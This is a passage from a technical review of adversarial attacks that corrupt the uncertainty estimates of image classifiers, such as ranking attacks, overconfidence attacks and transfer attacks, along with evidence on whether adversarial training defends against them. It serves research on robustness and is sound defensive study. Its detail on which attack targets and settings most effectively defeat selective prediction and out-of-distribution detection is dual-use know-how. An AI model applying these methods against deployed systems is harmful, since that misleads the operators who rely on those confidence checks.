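At the larger limit, 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, the single ResNet-50's ranking was close to the worst possible. EfficientNet-B0, another ImageNet network, got nearly all of its most confident 20% of answers wrong. Larger ensembles held up better at the smaller limit but lost most of that advantage at the larger one. The smaller limit is mostly of theoretical interest, because rounding to whole brightness levels would erase a change of 0.13 levels. It matters only if an attacker can feed unrounded values directly into the network.

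These changes are smaller than those in most attacks on accuracy because the image doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. The attack also doesn't have to succeed completely, since every wrong answer that moves ahead of a correct one makes the ranking a little worse.

Galil and El-Yaniv found that they could usually damage a dropout network's epistemic estimate more by attacking a quantity other than the variance. At the larger limit, attacking the variance gave VGG16 an average error of 41.5%, while attacking the softmax probability of a single pass with dropout off gave 56.6%. They suggest that the softmax probability gives an attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. That distance affects both kinds of uncertainty, so an attacker can disturb an epistemic estimate without targeting the disagreement between passes.

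SelectiveNet, a network trained specifically to decline difficult images, was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, its error rate on the images it accepted rose from 0.67% to 8.29% under attack.

A practical weakness of the attack is that the attacker must know which answers are right, although an accurate model of the attacker's own could supply most of that information. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights. With images crafted on ten other networks and a limit of 0.05, EfficientNet-B0's average error rose from 6.9% to 30.1%, which is worse than random ranking.

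### Making a classifier certain about everything

An attacker may also want to push uncertainty in one direction for all images. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds of attack that do this in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. Overconfidence attacks lower uncertainty so that a system accepts answers it should check, while underconfidence attacks raise it so that the system or its human operators have too much to check. They tested only overconfidence attacks.

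The attacks used PGD with perturbation limits of 1/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 networks that used dropout or ensembles of five. One attack minimised the variance of the predictions. Another, called the stabilizing attack, raised the probability of whichever class the network already favoured, and it lowered both variance and entropy more than the first. It works because pushing every pass towards the same class also removes the disagreement between passes. Accuracy on clean images doesn't fall because the labels stay the same.

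Ledda and colleagues call the entropy of the average prediction aleatoric uncertainty, but in the decomposition used here it is total uncertainty. Knowing that both this entropy and the variance fell isn't enough to determine how much the average entropy of the individual predictions changed.

They also tested an attack that aimed for a wrong class. Like Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack on dropout detection, it had to move each image through the region of high uncertainty around the decision boundary before uncertainty could fall. An attacker who doesn't care about the label doesn't have to cross that region.

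Ensembles were the least robust of the methods that combine several predictions. At 8/255, the attacks reduced their variance to about 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. This result is not directly comparable with Galil and El-Yaniv's finding that ensembles were more resilient than single networks, because they measured whether wrong answers ranked above right ones, while Ledda and colleagues measured how far the variance fell. A variance of 10⁻⁴ is already tiny and may be no more useful than 10⁻⁶. The variance may have fallen further in ensembles because the attacker can optimise against the same five networks that will make the prediction, whereas dropout draws new ones each time.

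The effect on unfamiliar images was more serious. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, and attacked the CIFAR-100 images, which were unfamiliar to the networks. Without an attack, rejecting uncertain images removed mostly CIFAR-100 images, as it should. When the attack changed those images enough, the networks began to reject the CIFAR-10 images first.

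Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, used attacks to both raise and lower a model's uncertainty. They trained a small Bayesian neural network on MNIST digits by variational inference and tested it on digits and on images of the letters A to J. Before the attack, the digits mostly had low entropy and the letters high entropy. With an L2 limit of 0.5, attacks that lowered the entropy of the letters nearly removed this difference, and attacks that raised the entropy of the digits were even more effective.

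An attacker who spreads the change evenly under an L2 limit of 0.5 can shift each pixel by only 0.018. The limit doesn't allow even one black pixel to turn white, so it rules out typical JSMA images.

The attack also defeated selective prediction. Before the attack, keeping only the lowest-entropy images from an equal mix of digits and letters gave high accuracy, since most of those images were digits. Under attack, accuracy dropped sharply whatever share of the images the network kept. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, but the result agrees with Ledda and colleagues' findings on larger networks.

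In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Arce and colleagues attacked a linear regression model with a fixed noise level. Aleatoric uncertainty in such a model is the same everywhere, so changing the input can affect only the epistemic part. With ten training examples, the attack raised uncertainty by moving most inputs away from the training data. They expected it to fail with a thousand examples, because little epistemic uncertainty would remain. Image classifiers lack this protection because the average entropy of their predictions varies from image to image, so an attacker can change the aleatoric estimate too.

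### Does adversarial training help?

Training on attacked images, the main defence against wrong labels, also seems to limit how far an attacker can move a network's uncertainty. *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (2025) provides the evidence. For each image, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that PGD could reach within its limit. When the span is small, an attacker has little room to mislead users by raising or lowering the network's uncertainty.

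They tested 15 CIFAR-10 networks at a limit of 8/255 and eight ImageNet networks at 4/255, all trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The average span was 0.34 to 0.92 nats on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, and 1.35 to 2.27 nats on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91. The CIFAR-10 figures exclude one network whose gradients were too unreliable for PGD.

The study also has a theoretical argument for two classes. If a fraction z of identical-looking images belong to the first class, ordinary training with unlimited data leads the network to output z. Suppose that an attacker can shift this output by up to β in either direction. The best output for a network trained under attack is then

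α = z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, α is 0.82. The entropy on the clean image rises from 0.325 to 0.471 nats, so the network is less confident than it should be. An overconfidence attack must therefore lower the entropy by more to reach any given low value. An underconfidence attack must approach the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder to reach. The formula proves only that, for a given β, clean images have higher entropy. The conclusion that the span is smaller rests on an informal argument.

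A small span doesn't guarantee a useful uncertainty estimate. The CIFAR-10 network with the smallest reliable span was also one of the least confident on clean images, with an average confidence about 39 percentage points below its accuracy. If a network gave every image the same entropy, its span would be zero, but the entropy would be no help in deciding which answers to trust.

Ledda and colleagues tested this point more directly with unfamiliar images. For six CIFAR-10 networks, they used entropy to separate ordinary test images from images of ten new classes, then lowered the entropy of the new ones. The ROC-AUC fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so that network was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones.

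The study didn't measure the spans of ordinary image classifiers. It did compare two networks that label every pixel of a photograph. The average span was 2.64 nats for the network with ordinary training and 0.25 nats for the one with adversarial training. The two networks had different designs, so training may not explain the whole difference.

Galil and El-Yaniv had earlier concluded that adversarial training gave no significant protection, but their figures are more mixed. At a limit of 0.0005, their attack raised the average error of an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 from 7.3% to 14.5%, and that of the ordinary version from 6.9% to 29.2%. At 0.005, the trained network did slightly worse, with an error of 57.0% against 55.3%. However, it was trained with AdvProp, which uses attacked images mainly to improve accuracy on clean ones, whereas the 2025 study chose networks for their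 robustness. The studies also used different measures, and a small shift in confidence can reverse the order of two answers that start close together.

Ledda and colleagues restrict their 2025 conclusion to aleatoric uncertainty. Each network they tested has a single set of weights, so it gives no measure of disagreement among predictions, and their theory assumes enough data to remove epistemic uncertainty. They did not test whether adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates based on disagreement among dropout passes or ensemble members.

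The protection is also unlikely to extend to few-pixel attacks. Suppose that changing 20 pixels makes a network give the wrong label. Fading those pixels gradually from their original values to their altered ones changes the network's outputs continuously, without altering any other pixels. At the point where the label switches, the entropy is at least 0.693 nats, as on any decision boundary. So whenever a few-pixel attack can change a label, an underconfidence attack can reach at least that entropy with the same pixels. In Zhong and Liu's tests, CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks misclassified most of the images they had originally classified correctly after 20 pixels were changed. Changing 20 pixels would therefore also be enough to make the networks seriously unsure about those images.
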